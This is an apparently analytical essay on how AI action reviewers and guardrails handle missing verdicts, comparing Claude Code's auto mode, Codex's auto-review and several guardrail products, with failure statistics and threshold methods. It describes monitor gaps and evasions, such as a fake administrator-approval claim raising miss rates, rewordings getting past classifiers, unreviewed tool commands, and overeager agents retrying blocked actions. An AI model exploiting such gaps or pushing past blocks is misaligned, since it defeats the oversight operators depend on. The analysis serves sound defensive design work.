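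The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The outage also affected products unrelated to bots. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare tool for telling people from programs, which was also down. At 13:05, engineers moved two affected services onto the older proxy. It had the same fault, but its failures did less damage to those services.

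The incident affected Cloudflare's email filter much less severely. The filter lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses and became less accurate at detecting spam, but it kept delivering mail. Some automatic moves of messages failed, and Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages. The company observed no critical effect on customers.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published a month later, identifies two places where a better default would probably have prevented any effect on customers. When the program could not read the new file, it should have used tested default values. When the Bot Management module failed anyway, the proxy should have let the traffic through with an acceptable substitute score. By then, another outage, on 5 December, had affected customers accounting for 28% of the company's web traffic and lasted about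 25 minutes. In its account of that outage, Cloudflare (2025) promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical systems and said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed.

In spring 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work. Its systems now keep the last configuration that worked, which the company calls failing stale. When they can't, they fail open or closed, as product teams have decided case by case. Bot Management fails open.

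The order seems sound for an AI safety check too, as long as the old data is recent enough to be useful and the program rejects bad data before overwriting the good. The choice to fail open applies less widely. An unwanted bot usually harms a website less than being offline does, so *C* is low. For a check on agents that move money, the same reasoning could favor failing closed.

### What guardrail products do by default

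An operator who buys or installs a safety check also gets its default for handling errors, even if nobody has reviewed that default. The documentation of five products shows no common default. Microsoft describes a filter that screens the prompts and outputs of models on its Azure cloud. Mend's *Error handling* covers a guardrail library, and TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* covers a gateway between applications and models. The other two products are Acteon's gateway and cdot65's plugin.

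| Product | When the check cannot run | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter | The request completes without filtering | The application can look for an error note in the reply |
| Mend | The request continues, and the result records that the check failed | A strict setting raises an error, so the application can block |
| TrueFoundry | Depends on the setting: "Enforce" blocks, while "Enforce But Ignore On Error" and "Audit" let the request through | The operator picks one of the three for each guardrail |
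| Acteon | The action is blocked | A setting switches to failing open |
| cdot65's plugin | The request is blocked | A setting switches to failing open |

Microsoft's default is easy to overlook because the unfiltered reply arrives with an ordinary success code. Only an error message inside the reply shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an earlier version of the guidance, tells developers to check for this message. An application that does so can fail closed by withholding the text, but one that reads only the status code will display it. Mend's terms could also mislead, because it calls the setting that lets the request continue "fail-safe", a term industrial safety engineers would normally use for the setting that stops it.

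Acteon used to fail open by default and now fails closed. Its documentation explains that timeouts can be forced and that operators who turn on a safety check expect it to block unchecked actions. It still recommends failing open for advisory checks on internal work that must not stall when an outside model is down, and asks operators to record the reason in the configuration file. It also advises them to base their main alarm on the number of errors, not the share of actions denied, because that share can stay flat or fall while an attacker bypasses the check.

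TrueFoundry suggests moving a new guardrail through its three settings in order. The guardrail starts in "Audit", which only logs violations. It then moves to the setting that blocks violations but ignores errors, and to full enforcement when the operator needs strict compliance. This protects users from an untested check, but an operator could easily stop at the second setting and forget that it fails open.

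Two older kinds of network security also let traffic through when a check doesn't finish. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure Lookup Timeout* describes a firewall that checks domain names against an online service and passes the request if no verdict arrives within a time limit, 100 milliseconds by default. Extreme Networks' *server-unreachable* documents a web filter that passes requests by default when its classification server is down, but can be set to block them. Both products carry a lot of ordinary traffic, for which *p* is presumably tiny.

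A setting for errors has no effect if the check never starts. TrueFoundry does not apply its output guardrails to streamed replies, because the guardrails need the complete text and these replies reach the user piece by piece. No error occurs, so even the "Enforce" setting blocks nothing. cdot65's plugin has a mode in which a scan runs only if the model requests it. The plugin does not allow failing closed in this mode, because a skipped scan never triggers a failure. A program can avoid this gap by acting only on an explicit approval and sending everything else to the chosen fallback, whether the check crashed, timed out or never ran.

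## What Claude Code and Codex do when no safety verdict arrives

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both use a model to approve actions. Anthropic calls this feature auto mode, and OpenAI calls it auto-review. According to both companies' documentation, if the reviewing model fails, in nearly every case the action does not run unless a person approves it.

When no verdict arrives, the fault usually lies in the reviewing model or the connection to it, not in a tool it consults. Anthropic says the auto mode classifier works from text that Claude Code supplies: the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not their results. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks the state of the files and adds what it finds. The classifier is therefore already close to a static evaluation.

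### How much work depends on the reviewer

Both tools use fixed rules to decide many actions without calling a reviewer. Claude Code runs most read-only actions and edits in the working directory without review, and sends most other actions, such as shell commands, to the classifier. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces, and reviews only requests to go outside it.

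*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. If the reviewer had been down, Codex would have stopped all 720, and about 93% of actions could still have run.

By the same figures, if every verdict was correct, failing open would have let 7 harmful actions through, while failing closed would have blocked 713 harmless ones. Failing closed is then better if one harmful action does more damage than blocking about 102 harmless ones. The reviewer sometimes approves harmful actions and blocks harmless ones, so the true threshold could be quite different. But a leaked password or a deleted database would probably do more damage than a hundred interrupted commands, especially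 if the agent can retry each one a few seconds later. Failing closed looks like the right default here, though each interruption would do more damage during a long outage.

### From server review to denial in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code can get a verdict in two ways. The server that runs the agent's model can review actions as part of the same request, or Claude Code can send separate requests to a classifier.

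Claude Code switches to its own classifier requests when the server does not review the session at all. This can happen because some platforms and regions don't have server-side review yet, or because a company's gateway or proxy strips out the request for review or the results. The classifier still checks actions when a proxy is misconfigured in this way.

If the server reviews the session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action. A verdict can be missing because the reply breaks off early, the results are unreadable, or the server's check times out. Claude Code can also deny an action if a user's script changes it after the review, because the verdict then covers a different action. Users who prefer the separate classifier requests can turn off server review before they start the program.

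The separate requests go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If the provider doesn't offer that model or the user's organisation excludes it, Claude Code substitutes the session's own model, or an Opus model if the session runs on one of Anthropic's Fable models. This substitution seems to be meant for long-term unavailability, because a temporary outage of the classifier model produces an error instead. Using the same model as both agent and classifier does little harm during an outage, since the agent stops too. The larger problem may be that the model reviews actions it proposed itself.

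A classifier request can fail in several ways, and Anthropic documents a different response to each:

| Why there is no verdict | What happens to the action | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded, rate-limited or unreachable | It does not run | Trying again after a few seconds, and doing read-only work if that fails |
| Claude Code cannot read the classifier's reply | It does not run | Trying again, which usually works |
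| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of earlier text in the conversation | It does not run | A new conversation, or manual approval; trying again fails |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | The user gets a manual prompt; in an unattended run, the action does not run | Shortening the conversation by hand |

When the safety filter refuses the request, Claude Code's message to the agent says that nobody has judged the action unsafe and that the agent should move on to other tasks. Since version 2.1.229, the message for an unavailable model can also include the cause, such as a rate limit or a timeout, which helps an operator distinguish a temporary fault from one that needs repair.

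The manual prompt for an overlong conversation applies only to Claude Code's own classifier requests. Under server review, an overlong conversation leads to a denial even if the user is at the keyboard, and further messages get the same result until the conversation is shorter. Before version 2.1.302, Claude Code did not shorten such conversations automatically on a direct connection to Anthropic.

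### Missing verdicts and real blocks

If the server keeps failing to return verdicts, Claude Code sometimes waits before denying an action, to delay the agent's next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's turn with a warning. The count resets when the user sends another message. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each of these actions immediately and never ended the turn, so an agent could have kept trying throughout an outage.

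Claude Code has separate limits for cases where the classifier does return a verdict and blocks the action. After 3 such blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change either limit.

The two counts call for different responses. Several real blocks suggest that the agent is trying to do something the user wouldn't want, or that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The user can usually tell which. Ten missing verdicts point to a problem with the server, the network or the length of the conversation, and approving one action will not fix it.

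Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted the separate safety filter's refusals as blocks by the classifier and gave the agent the same rejection message. Three refusals in a row could therefore have paused auto mode even though the classifier had not judged any of the actions.

### The user as a fallback

Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its servers. New sessions then start in a mode where the user must approve most commands. The user replaces the whole classifier, though Anthropic's own evidence suggests that users are a weak fallback.

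Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

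The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people pay more attention when prompts are rare, as they would be if used only as a fallback. Even at 17%, a person would approve most of the dangerous commands. This may be a good reason to deny actions during a short outage instead of passing them to the user, though Anthropic does not give this reason.

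The user may also fail to answer, so a human fallback needs a time limit, just as a database lookup does. When Claude Code recognises a command that would delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, it skips the classifier by default. In a terminal, it prompts the user instead and denies the command if two minutes pass without an answer. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

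### Runs with nobody at the keyboard

Claude Code can also run unattended, for example as one step in an automated software build. If 10 responses in a row arrive without a verdict, the run ends with an error. If the safety check instead blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in total, and the operator has not supplied a tool to answer permission prompts, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

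Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an original design in which an unattended run ended once it reached either limit on blocks. Under the current rules, an unattended run continues when the check keeps refusing, but stops when the check is broken.

One argument for continuing is that the classifier still reviews each new action that needs a verdict, and a few false blocks would otherwise end a job meant to run overnight. But the March post presented the limits as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pushing for a forbidden result, and an unattended run no longer has that backstop.

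The classifier missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests. If an agent made ten attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The real figure is probably lower because repeated attempts at the same action tend to resemble each other. An operator who runs agents unattended may still want to set a separate limit on repeated blocks.

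### Reports from subagents

Claude Code's agent can delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works separately and returns a report. The classifier reviews the delegated task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions under the usual rules, and its work and report at the end. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note that the main agent should verify the work before acting on it. Claude Code delivers even a report that the classifier has flagged, with a security warning at the top.

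The final review therefore fails open, although action reviews fail closed. This is reasonable because a report does nothing by itself, and the main agent's later actions still go through the usual checks. Discarding the report could also waste a lot of completed work.

The note is the weak point because it helps only if the main agent follows it. A bare warning did not help the agents that Panthi and Abdelfattah tested on other tasks, so the note's effect is worth testing. A false claim in a report, such as that all the tests passed, might also never lead to an action that the classifier would block.

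### How Codex handles a missing verdict

Codex's reviewer is a Codex agent. OpenAI gives it a compact transcript, including relevant tool outputs, and the exact action that needs approval. The reviewer can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, but it rarely does. The evaluation is agentic but usually works like a static one, so losing those checks would probably change few verdicts. OpenAI's description of failures does not cover what happens when a read-only check fails.

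According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an action does not run if the reviewer times out. Codex also fails closed if it cannot build the reviewer's prompt, run the review or read the result. Two 2026 posts on an independent blog about Codex disagree about what happens after a timeout. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* describes a denial, while *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* describes Codex passing the request to the user.

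Codex reports timeouts separately from denials because the agent should respond to them differently. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround, but to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. After a timeout, it tells the agent that the missing verdict is not proof of danger. A harmless command may only need a second attempt.

Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews of that turn. OpenAI calls this a circuit breaker, although it stops the agent rather than calls to a failing service.

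The two products would treat a long session differently because Codex's limit responds to a burst of denials, while Claude Code's limit on total denials also responds to a slow accumulation. If a reviewer denied 1% of actions, close to the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 total denials after about 2,000 reviews, even if nothing was wrong. At the same rate, Codex would almost never reach its limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews.

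Any result other than a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials, but OpenAI does not specify whether a timeout resets it too. If it does, an occasional timeout could prevent an agent from reaching three denials in a row, although the limit of 10 in 50 would still apply. OpenAI also lists no equivalent of Claude Code's stop after ten missing verdicts.

Users can override a denial by approving that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, so this probably would not help during an outage. To continue, the user would have to set Codex to send approval requests to them instead of the reviewer, which is the default setting.

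If the reviewer's preferred model is missing, Codex substitutes another, much as Claude Code does. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the March 2026 code change that introduced the reviewer, uses GPT-5.4 if the provider offers it and the session's own model otherwise.

Codex also has an optional network filter that depends on an external lookup. Before allowing a connection to a named site, the filter looks up the site's numerical address and blocks the connection if the address is not public. This makes it harder for an attacker to use an outside name to reach a machine on the user's private network. If the lookup fails or times out, Codex blocks the connection.

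A static check of the site's name alone would be a poor substitute for the lookup, because the danger lies in the address the name resolves to. An attacker who controls the name could also control the server that answers the lookup and make it fail on purpose. Failing closed is therefore sensible here, as it was for forced timeouts in the invented service.

### Failures in earlier versions

Both products have had faults in the review process itself. Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check until something refreshed the token. The denials were safe but disruptive, since token expiry is routine. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries the request once.

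An early version of Codex's reviewer sometimes finished without giving an assessment. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* traces one case to an error in the model service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's developers fixed the underlying fault and kept the rule that a failed review denies the action. The post recommends searching the logs for reviews without an assessment, because this would reveal an unreliable reviewer sooner than counting denials.

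Before version 2.1.236, a fault in Claude Code also let shell commands from its Monitor tool run in auto mode without classifier review. Users can write rules that approve a tool's actions in advance, and a rule that approved the whole Monitor tool stayed in force in auto mode. Anthropic now suspends such rules while auto mode is on.

The Monitor fault produced no error and left no verdict missing, so none of the responses to a failed review could have caught it. An operator could have found it by comparing the log of executed commands with the log of reviews.

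## Building the static check and measuring what it misses

An operator can build a static check from fixed rules, a stored copy of the data a tool would return, a trained classifier, a single model call with the policy in its prompt, or a mixture of these. Each part can settle different questions and goes out of date in its own way:

| Part | What it can decide | What the operator has to keep current |
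|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Exact limits and patterns, such as a payment cap | The rules and any running totals they use |
| Stored copy of the data | Whether an item was on the list at the last update | The copy |
| Trained classifier | Whether an item resembles the harm in its training examples | The training examples and the blocking threshold |
| One model call | Whether an item breaks a written policy | The policy text, the list of trusted systems and the threshold |

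### Rules and prompts

*What Can Be Enforced?* separates policies that a program can check exactly from policies that need judgement. Its example is an assistant that sends email and payments. A daily cap per recipient only requires adding up amounts, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access needs a single yes-or-no flag. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to check, because a classifier or model first has to recognise personal data and will sometimes get it wrong.

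Exact rules suit a fallback well because the wording of a request cannot change a sum. But they may depend on a tool without anyone noticing. If the day's payment totals are in the database that has just failed, the static check cannot apply the daily cap. The operator then needs either a recent copy of the totals on the machine that runs the check, or a small limit per payment that doesn't depend on the total.

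Fixed rules can also back up a model. In Temporal's programming guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a model rates a promotional message as safe. A rule then blocks the message because it contains an email address, and the program keeps the model's reasoning in the record. These rules can only make a verdict stricter, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past them.

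The classifier for Claude Code's auto mode has its policy written into its prompt. Anthropic supplies a fixed text with three slots, for the systems the user trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions. By default, the prompt has more than twenty block rules, and the only trusted system is the code repository the user is working in. If a company moves its files to a new storage service, the classifier may block harmless uploads until someone adds the service to the trusted list. When a check normally searches for the relevant policy clause, its static version needs the clauses in its prompt, and someone has to copy every policy change into that prompt.

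Extra input doesn't always improve a model's verdict. When Anthropic added tool results and the agent's messages to the input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

An operator who combines two fallible parts can have the program block a request whenever either part flags it. Suppose the first part misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of harmless ones, and the second misses 30% and wrongly blocks 4%. The combination then misses between 0% and 20% and wrongly blocks between 4% and 7%. Where it falls in those ranges depends on how often both parts fail on the same requests, which they may well do. In one test from *What Can Be Enforced?*, two models of 32 and 70 billion parameters judged 34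 selected attack instructions. For 41% of the instructions, a single rewording got past both models.

### A stored list that still needs its server

Google Safe Browsing lets browsers and other programs check web addresses against Google's lists of dangerous sites. It closely parallels the invented service's threat list because it uses an online lookup and falls back on a stored list.

In Google's *Real Time Mode*, the program checks an address by splitting it into several combinations of site name and path and computing a hash, a fixed-length code, for each. If any of the hashes is on a stored list of probably harmless sites, the program skips the online lookup and checks its stored threat list. Otherwise, it looks for an unexpired match in its cache of earlier replies. If it finds none, it sends the first four bytes of each hash to Google's server, which replies with the full hashes of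 known threats. A full match means "unsafe", and no match means "safe". If there is any network or server error, the result is "unsure", and the program checks the stored threat list.

This static check still depends on the server, because the stored threat list holds only the beginnings of hashes. Harmless addresses can share these by chance, so the program has to ask the server to confirm a match. According to Google's *Local List Mode*, if that request fails too, the result is "safe". During a complete server outage, a program that follows this procedure therefore passes every address except threats still in its cache, even if the address matches its stored list.

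The stored list helps with brief faults because the request for confirmation is a second chance to look up a suspicious address. Programs without room for a list can use Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode*, in which a failed lookup returns "safe" immediately. Failing open is easier to justify in a browser than in an agent that forwards links to a whole department.

An AI operator could avoid depending on the server in two ways. First, it could treat a partial match as a match during an outage. Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, so with two million entries on the list, a harmless hash matches by chance about once in 2,150 tries. If an address produces ten hashes, about 1 in 215 harmless addresses (roughly 0.5%) would be blocked. Second, the operator could store the full hashes, so that a match needs no confirmation. At 32 bytes each, two million of them take 64 megabytes instead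 of 8, which is a trivial amount on a server.

A full copy goes out of date, as browsers' lists of revoked certificates do. Google's *How To Guides* give this as a drawback of the stored list. If the copy updates hourly, a new entry is missing for half an hour on average, and for longer when an outage stops the updates. The operator should decide beforehand when the copy is too old to rely on.

### What a classifier has learned to catch

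*What Can Be Enforced?* tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, on two sets of cases. On 60 actions written for the study, such as forbidden payments and emails, the classifier caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted actions. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in the data that agents read, it caught 54% of the attackers' instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of users' tasks.

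The false-block rates are almost equal, so an operator who watched only those would not notice that the miss rate had tripled from 15% to 46%. The second set has only 35 attack instructions, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The classifier also received each instruction without the surrounding conversation. Even so, the paper's explanation is plausible, since an instruction to send someone a file can be an attack without containing any of the harmful content Llama Guard learned to recognise.

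The gap between kinds of harm can be even wider. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026), a study of content moderation, tested Llama Guard 3 on Chinese posts. Its F1 score was 74.1 for pornography, 29.4 for gambling and 12.0 for political content. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful items a check finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Much of the difference is probably because Llama Guard's training data and list of harms fit the platform's rules poorly.

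### Running the same cases twice

To find out what a static check would miss in an outage, the operator can collect cases with known correct verdicts and run each one with and without the tools. If the two runs used different cases, a difference in results might only mean that one set was harder.

Each case should include the replies that the tools gave at the time, and the run with tools should use them. If the operator looks up last month's requests in today's threat list instead, the full check benefits from entries that nobody had when the requests arrived. The run without tools should use the exact prompt, threshold and rules of the fallback. If the harmful cases are all requests that the full check once blocked, the full check will appear to miss almost nothing. Anthropic took its 52 real harmful actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged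 it afterwards.

Suppose the invented service has 1,000 harmful cases. The full check misses 50 and the static check misses 200, but the static check may catch some of the cases the full check misses. If both checks miss the same 40, switching to the static check lets through 160 cases that the full check caught and catches 10 that it missed. Those 10 are worth examining because the tools' output may have caused the full check to miss them.

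The operator should then split the results by type of harm. Harmless requests have no type of harm, but the operator can group them by the harmful requests they resemble. With invented figures that add up to the service's overall rates, the result might be:

| Type of harm | Harmful cases missed with tools | Missed without tools | Similar harmless cases blocked with tools | Blocked without tools |
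|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious links | 10 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 15 of 3,000 | 210 of 3,000 |
| Password theft | 20 of 350 | 25 of 350 | 15 of 2,000 | 40 of 2,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 20 of 400 | 25 of 400 | 20 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 |
| All | 50 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 50 of 10,000 | 300 of 10,000 |

Of the 150 additional misses, 140 are malicious links. The static check does nearly as well as the full check on payments, but an operator who saw only the overall miss rate of 20% would distrust it there.

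The split also changes what to do in an outage. If 1 in 1,000 requests of each kind is harmful, then by the earlier cost formulas, the static check is the best option for links when a miss is between about 175 and 1,550 times as bad as a false block. For payments, the range is about 11 to 15,800. An operator who considers a miss 2,000 times as bad as a false block for both should stop handling links and keep payments running on the static check.

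Scoring saved cases does not show what an agent does after a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* ran an agent through 949 tasks that contained hidden attacks, first without a check and then with a small model as the check. Attacks succeeded in 45 tasks without the check and 4 with it, but the check blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a second comparison of 389 tasks, the check prevented 34 attacks. Another 5 attacks succeeded only with the check running, apparently because a block led the agent to take different steps. Testing a fallback for agents therefore requires some complete runs as well as saved cases.

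### Two published comparisons

Few studies compare a safety check with and without its tools, and neither of the two here isolates the effect of an outage.

Zhang and colleagues had their check for posts that combine text and images sort 3,781 Twitter posts into six classes. The original model, without tools, was right 39.5% of the time. The version trained to use all three tools reached 65.5%, and the version that chose when to use them reached 63.4%. A version trained by simple fine-tuning reached 62.6%, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether it used the tools. If it didn't, the tools and the written reasoning together added only about 3 points. The most useful test would have been to run the trained model with its tools switched off, as in an outage.

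Wu and colleagues tested one kind of lookup that a moderator might use, a search for similar posts that already have a verdict. The table gives F1 scores for checks all based on Qwen2.5-7B, with about 250 test posts of each type.

| Type of post | Original model, no lookup | With lookup | Fine-tuned, no lookup | CARO, no lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 54.9 | 74.9 | 82.8 | 89.5 |
| Pornography | 81.9 | 83.7 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
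| Violence | 70.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 | 97.8 |
| Bias | 60.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 | 81.2 |
| Gambling | 84.3 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Harmless | 48.8 | 56.0 | 63.7 | 74.6 |

The lookup added about 20 F1 points for political and violent posts but less than 2 for pornography. If a check had to run without the lookup during an outage, about two thirds of the lost points would come from political and violent posts. But F1 combines the two error rates, so an operator could not use these scores in the cost formulas.

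The last two columns are more encouraging for a fallback, because fine-tuning without a lookup did better than the lookup on every type of post. CARO adds the lookup to training. For each training post, a program finds similar posts with known verdicts, and a larger model writes a comparison with them. The small model learns from these comparisons and later generates its own similar cases instead of searching for real ones. The check therefore needs no database, but generating the cases adds about 333 tokens, or word fragments, to each answer, so it takes longer than a plain verdict.

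This method works for knowledge that changes slowly, such as how moderators treat an ambiguous joke, but not for new entries on a threat list. It also seems to depend on training data that resembles real traffic. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on an English dataset, average F1 rose by 8.4 points on test posts from the same dataset but by only 3.4 and 1.7 points on two others.

### A separate threshold for the static check

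Many classifiers and models give each request a risk score, and the program blocks requests that score at or above a threshold. A threshold chosen for the full check will probably be wrong for the static one, because the scores no longer include the tool's evidence. A malicious link that scored 0.95 after a match on the threat list might score 0.3 without the match.

*What Can Be Enforced?* describes a way to set a threshold from a target miss rate *t*. The operater takes *n* harmful cases, scores them with the static check and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position *k*, where *k* is (*n* + 1)*t* rounded down. With 199 cases and a target of 5%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score and at most nine of the cases pass. If *k* is zero, the check has to block everything, so a 5% target requires at least 19 harmful cases and a 1% target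 at least 99.

With few cases, the threshold can be useless. On the AgentDojo tasks, half of the 35 attack instructions were too few for a 5% target, so all 23 models in the study had to block everything. At a 10% target, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. Model quality also matters. On the 60 actions written for the study, a 3-billion-parameter model with a 10% target wrongly blocked 58% of permitted actions, while a 7-billion-parameter model with the same target wrongly blocked only 3%.

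The target holds only on average, and only if future harmful requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker can break this second condition with little effort. *What Can Be Enforced?* added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action, and kept the threshold at 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, including a rise from 23% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B. A full check might be able to look up whether the approval exists, but a static check can't. It seems sensible for the static check's policy to treat every such claim as unverified, though the study did not test this.

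The operator can also choose the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false block. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the hypothetical static check's miss rate from 20% to 8% but raises its false-block rate from 3% to 10%. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, the stricter threshold reduces total harm only if a miss is more than about 583 times as harmful as a false block. If an attack raises the harmful share to 1 in 100, that ratio falls to about 58. An operator might therefore prepare two thresholds, one for ordinary faults and a stricter one for outages that someone seems to have caused deliberately.

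### A simpler check can be the stricter one

A static check doesn't have to miss more than the full one. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without any reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it objects, the second stage reads the same text again, reasons about it and decides. Neither stage uses tools, and Anthropic does not present the first as a fallback for the second. Its figures from March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, still show how two versions of one check can differ:

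| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With 52 cases, the difference between 6.6% and 17% is only five or six actions, so its size is very uncertain. Its direction follows from the design, because the second stage sees only what the first has flagged and can only turn a block into an approval. The 1,000 artificial cases show the same pattern with less noise.

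If a service like this lost its second stage, the first could keep working and would let fewer harmful actions through. But it would wrongly block about 850 of every 10,000 harmless actions, instead of 40. At these rates, if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the first stage alone is better overall when missing one harmful action is worse than wrongly blocking about 780 harmless ones.

A higher false-block rate would also make an agent reach its limit on blocked actions sooner. Claude Code pauses auto mode after 20 blocks in a session. A session of harmless actions would reach that limit after about 235 reviews on average at a false-block rate of 8.5%, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. With a strict fallback, the user could therefore have to take over decisions during an outage, unless the operator adjusts the limit along with the threshold.

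### When retrieved text makes matters worse

Some experiments suggest that a model might be safer without its tools. In *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web and sent them harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of one set without retrieval and 85% with Wikipedia. On a second set, its refusals fell from 75% to 68% with Wikipedia and to about 60% with web access. Telling the models to consider safety usually restored only part of the loss. Qwen2.5-3B's results are identical on both sets, including the margins of error, which looks like a copying mistake, but the other models show the same trend.

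In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had agents based on eight open models read a web page before answering a harmful request. Harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Even pages that warned against the behaviour increased harm, while pages on unrelated topics did not. For GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, the warning pages had a much smaller effect, less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

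These agents were trying to fulfil the request, whereas a safety check only has to judge it. Nawal and colleagues found that answers were less harmful when an agent fetched the page before seeing the harmful request, so part of the effect seems to come from having already started on a task. That part might not carry over to a safety check.

Retrieved text can also affect safety checks. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added documents to the input of several checks and found that a single document was enough to change their verdicts, mostly by causing more misses. Adding more had little further effect. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 a request together with a web page. It flagged 86.1% of the pairs when the request was openly harmful, and none of 488 harmless pairs. When they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35.0%. The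 verdict depended much more on the request than on the page, so losing the page might have little effect on this check when the request is openly harmful. But the test never removed the page, so it did not measure this directly.

The documents in these experiments also differed from what a safety tool returns. A web page chosen to help answer a question adds a lot of text unrelated to the verdict, while a threat list returns one fact about the address in the request. The similar cases in the study by Wu and colleagues came with verdicts attached and improved the scores.

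A theorem in *What Can Be Enforced?* helps reconcile these results. For a single decision, extra information can never worsen the best achievable balance between misses and false blocks, because an ideal check could ignore it. A real model with a fixed prompt has no such guarantee, since irrelevant text may sway it. The operator therefore has to measure whether a given check gains or loses from its tools, again by type of harm. Where the static check does just as well on a type of harm, the operator can stop calling the tool for those requests in normal operation too, and an outage will no longer affect them.

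## How fast the switch must be

Most safety checks hold a request until they have a verdict. The request can't do harm while it waits, so the deadline comes from the user, who may lose patience, or from the calling program, which usually has its own time limit. A check that runs alongside an action must reach a verdict before the action does irreversible harm.

A fallback is useless if its result arrives after the caller's deadline. Suppose the assistant in the invented service stops waiting for the safety check after 5 seconds, but the check spends 6.6 seconds trying to reach the threat list before it switches to static evaluation. The static check would pass any test run on it alone, but in an outage its verdicts would always arrive too late.

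Hadrian's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway between applications and models, describes two ways to check a prompt. By default, the gateway checks the prompt before sending it to the model. In concurrent mode, it sends the prompt to the check and the model at the same time, and withholds the reply until the check has finished. A one-second check then adds no delay to a reply that takes three seconds. By default, the gateway checks streamed replies only after the whole text has reached the user, so even an instant check can be too late to keep harmful text from the user.

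### Deriving the deadline from the hazard

ISO 26262, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls this kind of deadline the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), a vehicle's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within that time. fusabitesize's blog post *FTTI* (2024) uses 500 milliseconds as its example for unintended acceleration. If detection took 300 milliseconds, the car would have 200 left to cut the power.

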